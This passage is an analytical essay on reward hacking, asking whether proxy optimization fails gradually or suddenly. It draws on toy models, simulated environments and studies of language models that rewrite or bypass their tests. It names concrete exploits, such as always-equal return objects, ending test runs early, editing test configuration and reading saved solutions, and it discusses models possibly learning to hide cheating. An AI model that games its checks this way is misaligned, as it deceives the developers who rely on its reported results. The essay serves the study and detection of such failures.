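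When tampering again requires two hours of setup, the score has two peaks, one with only honest work and one with 27 minutes of it. The score is lower between them because the agent has given up honest work without yet gaining much from tampering. The optimum jumps from the first peak to the second when the agent has about 4.33 hours in total, and the target falls from 8.3 to 2.7. This drop is smaller than before but happens at a lower number of hours, because the agent can now divide its time.

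Strict concavity doesn't guarantee that the optimum moves slowly. Suppose the agent chooses x between −1 and 1 to maximize θx − 0.005x². The best choice moves continuously from −1 to 1 as θ rises from −0.01 to 0.01, so anyone who raises θ in steps of 0.1 would see a jump.

A language model's options are texts, and there is usually no text halfway between an honest program and a rigged test. Developers can instead optimize the probabilities of different texts, since any two sets of probabilities can be mixed. The average score is linear in these probabilities, so several policies can still tie for the best. Subtracting a KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so the best policy is unique and changes continuously as the pressure increases.

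Xu proves a similar result for entropy regularization, which gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, scaled by a temperature α. If the reward changes by at most ε, the probability of any set of actions in any situation changes by at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.002, the limit is 1 percentage point at α = 1. At α = 0.01 it is 100 percentage points, which allows any change in probability. The guarantee therefore weakens as α falls and the agent gets closer to always choosing the best-scoring action.

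### Imperfect optimizers and rare exploits

A gradualist can reply that no real system maximizes perfectly. Suppose the coding agent again has to pick one strategy, but picks at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × score), so that a larger β makes it choose the higher score more reliably. At β = 1, it tampers 2% of the time with three hours, 12% with four and 51% with five. Developers who check its work would find the problem long before the strategies' scores are equal. At β = 10, it tampers in about one in 19,000 tasks with 4.5 hours, but 64% of the time with five.

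The gradualist is right that randomness makes the change gradual, but the change can still happen over a very small increase in pressure. Randomness also lowers the agent's score, because the agent sometimes takes the lower-scoring strategy. Developers who want a better score therefore have a reason to reduce the randomness, which removes some of the early warning.

Best-of-n is an imperfect optimizer too, because it can choose only among the answers it draws. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* works through an exact case with five possible answers. The answer with the highest proxy score scores only 0.1 on the target, and the model gives it 0.5% of the time. A perfect maximizer would always choose it. Under best-of-n, the average target score rises from 0.31 with one draw to 0.68 with eight, then falls to 0.29 with a hundred and 0.10 with a thousand. Developers could notice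 the decline at many values of n.

An exploit is harder to catch when it is much rarer. Let p be the probability that a single draw is an exploit that outscores every other answer. Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever at least one of the n draws is one, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 1 − e^(−np). *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) cites the same formula for the chance of drawing at least one correct answer. Repeated sampling is so useful because that chance rises with n, but the chance of drawing an exploit rises in the same way.

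Suppose p is one in a million. A test run here means one complete use of best-of-n, including all n draws.

| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that a run returns the exploit | Runs for a 50% chance of seeing it | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 694 | 2,996 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 70 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 7 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 | 3 |

Suppose developers increase n tenfold at a time and do 300 test runs at each setting. At n = 1,000 they have a 26% chance of seeing the exploit. At n = 10,000 the chance is 95%, even though the exploit still accounts for only 1% of results. If they recognize it, they can stop there, so the gradualist reply holds in this case.

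But the early tests need as many draws as the later ones. Every row takes about three million draws in total for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit. After wide release, a service that handles a million requests a day at n = 1,000 would return about a thousand exploits a day.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves differently. Its ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × score), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the exploit again has an original probability of one in a million and scores one point more than the other answers, which all tie.

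| β | Share of answers that are exploits | Answers tested for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.005% | about 54,900 |
| 8 | 0.3% | 1,007 |
| 12 | 14% | 20 |
| 16 | 90% | 2 |

Doubling β from 8 to 16 raises the share of answers that use the exploit from 0.3% to 90%. Developers who test 300 answers at β = 8 have a 41% chance of seeing no exploits, yet most answers from the next version, at β = 16, will use the exploit. Doubling n in best-of-n can't cause such a large increase.

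The exploit makes up half the answers when β equals ln((1 − p)/p) divided by its lead in points, which gives β = 13.8 here. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression for the pressure at which a flawed judge's errors take over. A rarer exploit takes over at a higher β, but its rise from 0.1% to 50% of answers still takes an increase in β of about 6.9 divided by the lead. For an exploit with a five-point lead, that increase is only 1.4.

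Under exponential weighting, the exploit is far less dangerous when its lead in proxy score is small. Khalaf and colleagues assume in their mathematics that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the exploit occupies the top millionth of that range, it makes up only about 14 answers in a million at β = 14. Best-of-n depends only on how the answers rank, so the size of the lead makes no difference. Developers therefore can't tell from β or n alone how close they are to trouble.

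Dandapanthula and colleagues computed the effect for a language model answering trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. At β = 4, the weighted model chose it 37.7% of the time. A modest test would easily detect a 3.1% error rate, but someone who saw it might reasonably dismiss it as ordinary unreliability and not expect it to grow twelvefold.

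The takeover can also come from many wrong answers whose scores vary widely. Yano and colleagues analyse the case where the scores of right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and eventually gets worse. With m for the difference in averages and s for the difference in standard deviations, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

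n = exp(m²/(2s²)).

With m = 1, this is about 7 draws for s = 0.5, about 3,000 for s = 0.25, and about 270,000 for s = 0.2. The formula is only a first approximation, but it shows how strongly the crossing depends on s, which developers would have to estimate from limited data. Yano and colleagues also propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It sorts the scores into two groups and assumes that the group with the higher average is correct. If a cluster of exploits scored highest, the rule would treat that cluster as correct.

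Some new training methods deliberately make optimizers better at finding rare high scores. Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to maximize the *logarithm* of its chance of exceeding a randomly chosen score. On that scale, going from one success in a million to two counts as much as going from 10% to 20%. The method helped models escape mediocre solutions in tasks such as maze navigation and code optimization. If a model finds an exploit that earns a rare high score, this method should reinforce it sooner than ordinary training would.

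### Results that depend on the training path

Training usually improves a model through many small changes, not by comparing every possible policy. This is a form of local search, so it can stay at one optimum even after a different one becomes better. Suppose the coding agent starts out honest and can divide its time between honest work and tampering, which takes two hours to set up. If it only tries shifting a few minutes at a time to tampering, every shift loses points because the first two hours of tampering earn nothing. The agent therefore stays honest however large the budget becomes.

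An agent that tries larger changes eventually leaves the honest peak. If it can move up to three hours at once, it finds an improvement when the budget passes about 5.6 hours. It then keeps moving time away from honest work until only 27 minutes of it remain, and the target falls from 9.5 to 2.7. If it can move at most 2.5 hours at once, it stays at the peak until the budget reaches about 12.4 hours, when the target falls from 14.1 to 2.7. More cautious search therefore delays the failure but makes the drop larger. In both cases, the score and the target agree exactly until the agent leaves the peak.

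The path also affects whether developers can undo the failure by restoring an earlier setting. Suppose developers cut the budget of an agent that is already tampering, and from then on it changes its behaviour only in small steps. It keeps tampering until the budget falls to about 2.4 hours, because at any larger budget a small step back towards honest work loses points. At four hours, an agent that has always been honest scores 8 on the target, while one that was tampering before the cut scores 2.7. Restoring a saved copy from before the change would solve this if the developers kept one and know which copies are unaffected.

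In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed a path-dependent exploit in two small language models. They trained the models on medium and hard programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their solutions. In about the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but usually failed, because their own programs couldn't pass the new tests. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, with little success. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always passed, and this soon became their dominant behavior. The pattern held for both models across five random seeds.

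Whether training led to honest solving or tampering depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. On easier problems, the stronger of the two models kept solving honestly and never returned to tampering, although it still had permission to. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models tampered successfully sooner under lower limits.

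The experiment partly supports the gradualist, because anyone who read the models' programs would have seen attempted tampering from the first step. But someone who looked only between steps 10 and 25 would have seen the attempts decline and might have concluded that training had fixed the problem. In another experiment, in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), switching to an accurate reward cut the hacking rate from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps, but hacking rebounded quickly when the exploitable reward returned.

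### What smaller steps can do

Taking smaller steps lets developers make the first loss as small as they like if the target declines smoothly, but not if it jumps. Suppose the agent has to pick one strategy. If developers raise its budget from four hours to five, they find the target at zero. If they instead raise it by a hundredth of an hour at a time, they find the target at zero at 4.98 hours. The smaller steps show more precisely where the change happened and give developers two nearly identical versions to compare, which should make the cause easier to find, but the target still falls by all 8.9 points at the first failure.

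Smaller steps are more useful when randomness has smoothed the jump. In the exponential-weighting example, developers who go straight from β = 8 to β = 16 miss most of the warning. Raising β by one at a time takes them through β = 10, where exploits are about 2% of answers and 300 tests would almost certainly reveal one. The benefit depends on running enough tests at each step, and on the exploit's lead being small enough that exploits take several steps to become common.

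Developers can also test in advance the kinds of answers a more strongly optimized system would give. Dandapanthula and colleagues developed a method for this called envelope sampling. They first optimize a model against the flawed judge, then sample its answers with extra weight on the less likely ones. Experts label those answers, and developers use the labels to correct the judge before the real training begins.

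In the trivia experiment, sampling the original model 256 times and correcting the judge's scores for those answers left the error at β = 4 above 33%. With 256 envelope samples, the error fell to 2.1%, below the original model's 3.1%. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 samples from the original model. That ratio is close to 1/0.031, which the theory predicts for an original model with a 3.1% error rate.

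Another test of the method used a model that wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The AI judge favoured complete notes, including ones with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Another AI rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those eight came from the original model, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. At the 1.6% rate, eight notes had only about a 12% chance of including even one such note. When the eight were envelope samples, the share fell to 1.0%. A language model labelled the notes in place of doctors, so the experiment shows that the sampling worked, but not that doctors would have approved the results.

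Envelope sampling helps the gradualist because it can reveal a failure before developers release the system that would exhibit it. But its guarantee assumes that the judge is fairly close to the truth, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge developers usually can't verify. The method also can't find exploits that even the strongly optimized model is too unlikely to produce or can't yet carry out.

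## When new strategies come within reach

The coding agent that switched strategies at 4.97 hours could have tampered with its tests earlier, but doing so would have earned it fewer points. A system can also fail suddenly because it becomes able to do something new. Suppose another agent earns one point per unit of skill by working honestly. Breaking into the grading program would earn it 20 points but requires a skill of at least 8. At a skill of 7.9, the agent writes honest code and scores 7.9 on both the proxy and the target. At 8, it breaks in, so the proxy rises to 20 and the target falls to zero.

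Developers who calculate what each strategy would earn can see tampering catching up with honest work, but only if the agent can already tamper. Before then, the calculation gives no warning, because breaking in is worth 20 points throughout and the only change at a skill of 8 is that the agent becomes able to do it.

The proxy also behaves differently. Because a new option has suddenly appeared, Berge's theorem no longer applies, and the score jumps by 12 points. Developers can look for such jumps. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, manually inspected the runs with unusually high scores on one set of tasks and caught OpenAI's o3 model cheating (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). But like the steeper slope in the earlier example, the jump appears only once the failure has begun.

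### Larger networks in four simulated worlds

The classic experiment on added capability used small neural networks. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) defined an exactly computable target for each of four simulated environments. They then trained networks by reinforcement learning on nine flawed proxies and measured the effect on the target.

In the traffic environment, a network drives some of the cars on a highway. In the pandemic environment, it sets social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The other two environments are Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river, and a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin. Pan and colleagues mainly varied the number of parameters, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

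| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Target fell in larger networks | Sharp drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
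| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

The highway merge shows how a sharp drop can happen. The designers want short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from the ramp, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Suppose twenty cars slow from 25 metres per second to 22 to let one car in, and all 21 then travel at 22, so the average is 22. If the car stays stopped on the ramp instead, the other twenty keep going at 25 and the average rises to 23.8, even though the people in the stopped car never get to work.

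The larger networks may not have gained a new ability here. A very small network can output "brake" in every situation, so the smaller ones could probably have represented this policy, and training just didn't find it. Pan and colleagues' definition of optimization power covers both possibilities, because it is based on the policies that an agent's search effectively includes. The difference matters to developers because a system is safe for now from a strategy beyond its ability, but if training merely failed to find the strategy, another run of the same size might succeed.

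The pandemic case looks more like a new skill. Each day the network receives test results and raises, lowers or keeps the current level of restrictions. Larger networks tightened restrictions sooner, before hospitals filled up, which requires detecting weak signs of an outbreak. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The proxy left out the political cost of imposing restrictions while few people are visibly ill, and the larger networks did worse on a target that included this cost. Many public-health officials would prefer the larger networks' policy anyway, so this is a milder failure than the merge.

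Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways, each in one environment. The target fell when the cars could control their acceleration more finely, and it fell slightly when the pandemic network received more test results. The proxy stayed about the same in both cases, so anyone who watched only the proxy would have missed the declines. Longer training on Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, first raised the target and then lowered it. Larger networks had done no harm with that flaw, so the "No" in the table applies only to network size.

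### The harmless proxies and the slow failure

For four of the nine proxies, the target did not fall as the networks grew. In one of these cases, Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the ordinary game score as the target. Larger networks flew better, survived much longer and raised the score by passing checkpoints, even though the proxy discouraged shooting enemies, which is how players normally score. Some agents did find a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the clock runs, so they survived without playing.

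Of the nine proxies, four measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights, and three of those did no harm. The other five measured a different quantity, left one out or covered too small an area, and four of them did harm. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that developers should worry more about what a proxy omits than about its exact weights.

The diabetes case went wrong without a sharp drop, as a gradualist would expect. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the target was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin to do it. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, lowering the chance of an emergency by one percentage point saves $13.50, which pays for about 42 units. The larger networks'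 extra insulin cost more than they saved on emergency visits. Someone who added up the insulin bills could have seen the cost rising and chosen a smaller network.

These results support the weak form of the gradualist reply and count against the strong form. One of the five failures gave a usable trend. Extrapolating from smaller networks would not have been enough in the other four, as Pan and colleagues conclude.

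Checking the proxy against the target on familiar behaviour would not have reliably revealed the problem either. The researchers ran each policy 30 times and calculated the correlation between the two scores. It was strong in most cases, even where optimizing the proxy lowered the target score.

### Detecting a bad policy without measuring the target

Pan and colleagues proposed a way to catch such failures when nobody can observe the target. A detector receives a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that people have checked. It runs an unknown policy and compares the actions the two would probably take in the same situations. A large difference counts as a warning.

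To test this, one author labelled policies as acceptable or problematic based on their target scores and dropped the ambiguous ones, which left 74 policies in five tasks. Each detector measured the difference between the two policies with either the Jensen-Shannon or the Hellinger formula, then took the mean or the range of that difference over a run. The percentages below are the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%.

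| Task | Policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merge, area too small | 16 | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merge, speed for commuting time | 23 | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 13 | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The detectors based on mean differences did little better than guessing when average speed replaced commuting time, the case where the network stops the car. The detector based on the range worked best for the pandemic task but poorly for another of the merge tasks. Developers would therefore need to know what kind of failure to expect before choosing a detector. The percentages are also rough, since 81% on ten policies means ranking 17 of 21 pairs correctly.

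A more basic problem is that the approach measures how unusual a policy is, not how harmful it is. A larger network that found a better way to merge would also differ from the trusted one. Pan and colleagues suggest using detectors in training to remove bad behaviour, but warn that the detector would then have to withstand a policy being optimized against it.

### Are the thresholds artefacts of measurement?

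A gradualist might answer that sharp drops look sharp only because of how researchers measure them. Researchers have had a similar dispute about useful abilities. In 2022, several researchers reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", which smaller models lacked and which appeared suddenly at unpredictable sizes. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these thresholds came from how researchers scored the models.

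Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer, and the test counts it as correct only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
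| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Steady improvement at predicting single digits looks like a sudden ability to do arithmetic when only whole answers are scored. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the stricter score but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The researchers also created apparent thresholds in image models by choosing a suitable score. They added that none of this rules out real emergent abilities.

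Later work has confirmed part of this. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a study in which continuous scores made five common benchmarks over 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the final computing power. But some thresholds remain when the score changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models began to improve on two multiple-choice exams only once their ability to predict text passed a certain level, whether the score was the number of right answers or the probability the model gave to the right one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists further tasks where performance still jumps, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature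 and concludes that the choice of score explains some reported thresholds but not all.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that doesn't fully support either side. Researchers usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times with different random starting points, then tested them on additions longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models split into those that had learned the general method and those that hadn't. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on luck.

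The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, and they also appeared in a real language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers reset part of this model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned the answer format and others scored near zero. There was also a real threshold in model size, below which no model learned the addition method and just above which a successful group appeared at once.

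This is useful to gradualists, because some runs can succeed at a much smaller size than most runs need. If one run in ten learns an exploit, developers who train 29 copies have a 95% chance of finding it while it is still uncommon. But as Zhao and colleagues say, training a large model many times costs too much.

#### Whether this explains the sharp drops in the target

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute false thresholds to three things: all-or-nothing scores, too few test questions and too few large models. The scoring explanation doesn't fit Pan and colleagues' results, because commuting time is already continuous and the change is visible in what the car does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends switching to a continuous score before claiming a threshold, and the merge case already meets that condition.

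Too little testing could explain part of the sharpness. For the detection tasks, Pan and colleagues averaged five runs of each traffic policy. If a smaller network stopped the car in one run out of ten, there would be a 59% chance that it never did so in five runs.

The number of networks is a larger gap in the evidence. Networks of intermediate size might have behaved in intermediate ways, and Pan and colleagues don't say how many times they trained each size. The red line they draw at a threshold might mark the size at which one run happened to learn to stop the car. Training each size fifty times and counting how many networks stop the car would show whether it does. If the share rose slowly from 2% to 90% as the networks got larger, the drop would still be real for each network, but developers with enough runs could have anticipated it.

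Even if scoring fully explained the sudden jumps, the danger would remain, because some harms are all-or-nothing. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. The table for ten-digit answers applies here too, though no researcher chose the all-or-nothing scoring. As the chance of success at each step rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the chance that the break-in succeeds rises from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues' lesson is still useful, because developers can forecast the break-in by measuring each step separately. But they have to know the steps, and they usually don't for an exploit that nobody has thought of.

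### Reward hacking in recent language models

Pan and colleagues could change a network's size and leave everything else alone, but outsiders who compare commercial models can't, because each release also differs in its training. The results of these comparisons are mixed.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 attempts in which AI agents had passed a test. Language-model judges read the record of each attempt and looked for evidence that the agent had knowingly cheated in a way that affected its grade. The clearest trend was on SWEBench Pro, a set of programming tasks, where a project's saved history sometimes contained the solution. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which the judges confirmed cheating.

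| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Among the tasks that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, there were 70 on which only GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and 1 on which only GPT-5.1 did. Luo and colleagues conclude that newer models were reaching exploits that earlier ones had not. That fits the idea of new strategies coming within reach, but reading a project's history takes a single command, which GPT-5.1 could surely have run. As with the car on the ramp, the newer models may be more inclined to use a strategy that was already available.

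The rise could also be quick. On Terminal-Bench, another set of computer tasks, confirmed cheating went from 1 task in 78 with GPT-5.5 to 10 in 78 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The fall afterwards is hard to interpret. A model that stops cheating on a task often fails it instead, which removes the task from the count. Luo and colleagues checked for this by looking only at tasks that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had both passed, and the rate still fell from 67% to 11%. But they don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because the models may not all have had the same access to project histories and the internet.

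Other tests show less cheating by stronger models. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking declined as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' results on tests they could see with their results on hidden ones. Nearly all agents did well on the visible tests, but stronger agents did much better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two results was smaller, though never zero. This smaller gap contradicts Luo and colleagues less than it seems to, because weak agents write brittle code that fits only the visible tests. The gap therefore shrinks as programming improves, even if deliberate cheating becomes more common.

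Training may matter more than size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found reward hacking rates from 0%, for two Claude models, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1-Zero that differs in reinforcement learning, had a rate of only 0.6% on the same test. It treats this as suggestive evidence from one family of models and warns against inferring any general effect of scale from such comparisons. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some small models began cheating during reinforcement learning when the target stopped rising, and others when it fell.

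A model's environment can also make a strategy available to it. Luo and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 cheated in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because only the first let it see how the scoring worked. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted exploits in 21 text games and found that how often a model used them in one setting did not predict how often it did in another. A low cheating rate on familiar tests is therefore weak evidence about what a model will do with new tools or permissions.

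A model that learns an exploit may also start to behave differently elsewhere. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and others, November 2025). Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, describe the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. By their account, Anthropic took models from their initial training through to reinforcement learning on its own coding tasks, and models that discovered how to cheat on those tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha and colleagues looked for the effect outside a company's production training and report some of it there too. If the effect is general, it is hard to judge how serious a first failure is from the exploit alone. A rigged programming test does little harm, but it could come with a change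 in how the model treats its users. That change would also give developers more places to notice that something had gone wrong.

Cheating makes it harder to measure a model's capability, and therefore how much capability increases at each step. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

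METR nevertheless found it reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported it. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra's rate of zero on SWEBench Pro could mean that developers fixed the problem or that the model learned to hide it.

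## Signals that come before the failure

A sudden change in behaviour is less of a problem for the gradualist reply if it has a precursor, meaning something measurable that changes beforehand. Pan and colleagues' detectors compare a model's actions with those of a trusted policy, so they can find odd behaviour only after it has started. A precursor would let developers act while the model still behaves well.

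The best-known example comes from small networks that learned arithmetic. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied "grokking", in which a network masters its training examples early, fails on new examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets those right too. The networks learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). The researchers worked out the finished algorithm, which turns each sum into a rotation around a circle, and then measured how much of it was present earlier in training. The algorithm had grown steadily during the long period when the networks still failed on new examples.

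Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive such measures by analysing the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). This limits their use as warnings, because developers would need the measure before the failure exists.

### Three abilities that appear before frequent hacking

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Mohammad Beigi, Ming Jin and Lifu Huang looked for a precursor of reward hacking. They used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competition programming problems. The proxy was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set. A program could exploit this set in three known ways, by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the test run early, or altering a configuration file that the tests use. The target was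 the share passed in the complete set, which was not used in training. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the target.

At each checkpoint, the researchers measured three abilities:

- judging whether a program really solves the problem
- predicting whether a limited set of tests would accept it
- explaining how a program that fails the task could still pass the tests.

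Researchers read the reasoning the model wrote while it worked and asked it direct questions about a fixed set of programs. They also looked for matching patterns in its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Two other AI models graded the written evidence from 0 to 5, and human checkers agreed with 92% of the grades when these were reduced to high or low.

| Ability | Step at which activations showed it | Step at which direct questions showed it |
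|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the proxy accepts | 43 | 47 |
| Reasoning about exploits | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began near step 164. About a third of the exploit knowledge that the direct questions revealed was missing from the model's written reasoning.

"Sustained" here means that at least a quarter of the model's answers were hacks at two evaluations in a row, so the first hack appeared before step 164. In one example, the model already returned the always-equal object at step 40 and reasoned that this was a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. The model defended 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct at step 40 and 14% at step 200. The three abilities therefore preceded frequent hacking, but the model produced some hacks before it could explain what was wrong with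 them.

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the abilities contribute to hacking. Removing the matching patterns from the model's activations lowered its hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while its accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. Because the change also produced more ordinary failures on the flawed tests, the researchers present it as evidence about what causes hacking, not as a clean fix.

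### How much warning the combined score gives

The researchers combined the three abilities into one score, the share of a fixed set of known hacks for which the model's answers to the direct questions earned at least 4 out of 5 on every ability. The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking.

The score is most useful if it adds information that the current hacking rate doesn't. To check this, Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and sorted them by both measures. The table gives the hacking rate twenty steps later.

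| Current hacking rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high score later hacked more than those that already hacked often but had a low score. This is the study's best evidence for the gradualist, because developers who looked only at behaviour would have worried about the wrong checkpoints.

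The 40-step lead is less certain because it depends on the threshold the researchers chose. They call their choice of 0.35 descriptive and report that the order of events was the same for nearby thresholds. The score reached 0.55 only about 20 steps before sustained hacking, and 0.15 more than 60 steps before. But an honest model scores roughly 0.15, so an alarm set there would go off all the time. A fair test would fix the threshold in advance and apply it to new runs, including some in which the model never hacks.

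Developers who could run the complete tests would have had another warning, because the target peaked at 0.49 near step 100, before the combined score reached 0.35, and later fell to 0.12. The combined score is therefore most useful when measuring the target throughout training is impractical. Even then, developers need to measure the target at least once to know which programs in the fixed set are hacks.

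A smaller model's score was also little help in predicting how much a larger model would hack. In the same setup, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended training with a score of 0.10 and a hacking rate of 8%, while one with 7 billion ended with 0.62 and 48%. Developers who had tested only the smaller model would have had no reason to expect the jump.

### What happened when the tests changed

Near step 180, the model was hacking 40% of the time and had a combined score of 0.74. Beigi and colleagues made several copies of it and continued training each with a different reward, without telling the model about the change.

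In three copies of the model, two of the three weaknesses were fixed, and hacking shifted to the exploit that still worked. Sixty steps later, the copies used that exploit in 49% to 61% of their answers, depending on which one remained. Their ability to explain it rose 12 to 17 steps before their use of it did. Warning signs can therefore appear again after a partial repair, but they leave less time to act.

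Another copy received the complete tests as its reward. Its hacking rate fell to 3%, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The low hacking rate therefore did not show that the model had lost the ability to hack.

Someone who watched only the score would have made the opposite mistake. Under the honest reward, the model had a high score but rarely hacked, and nothing suggests it would have started hacking again if the reward had stayed honest. The 37% forecast in the table applies to models that continue training on flawed tests. Of the rewards tried, only a random one brought the score back down towards 0.15.

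The score measures an ability that is also useful for honest work. A good code reviewer, for example, has to know how a wrong program could pass a set of tests. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score among models of similar size, at 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned ones.

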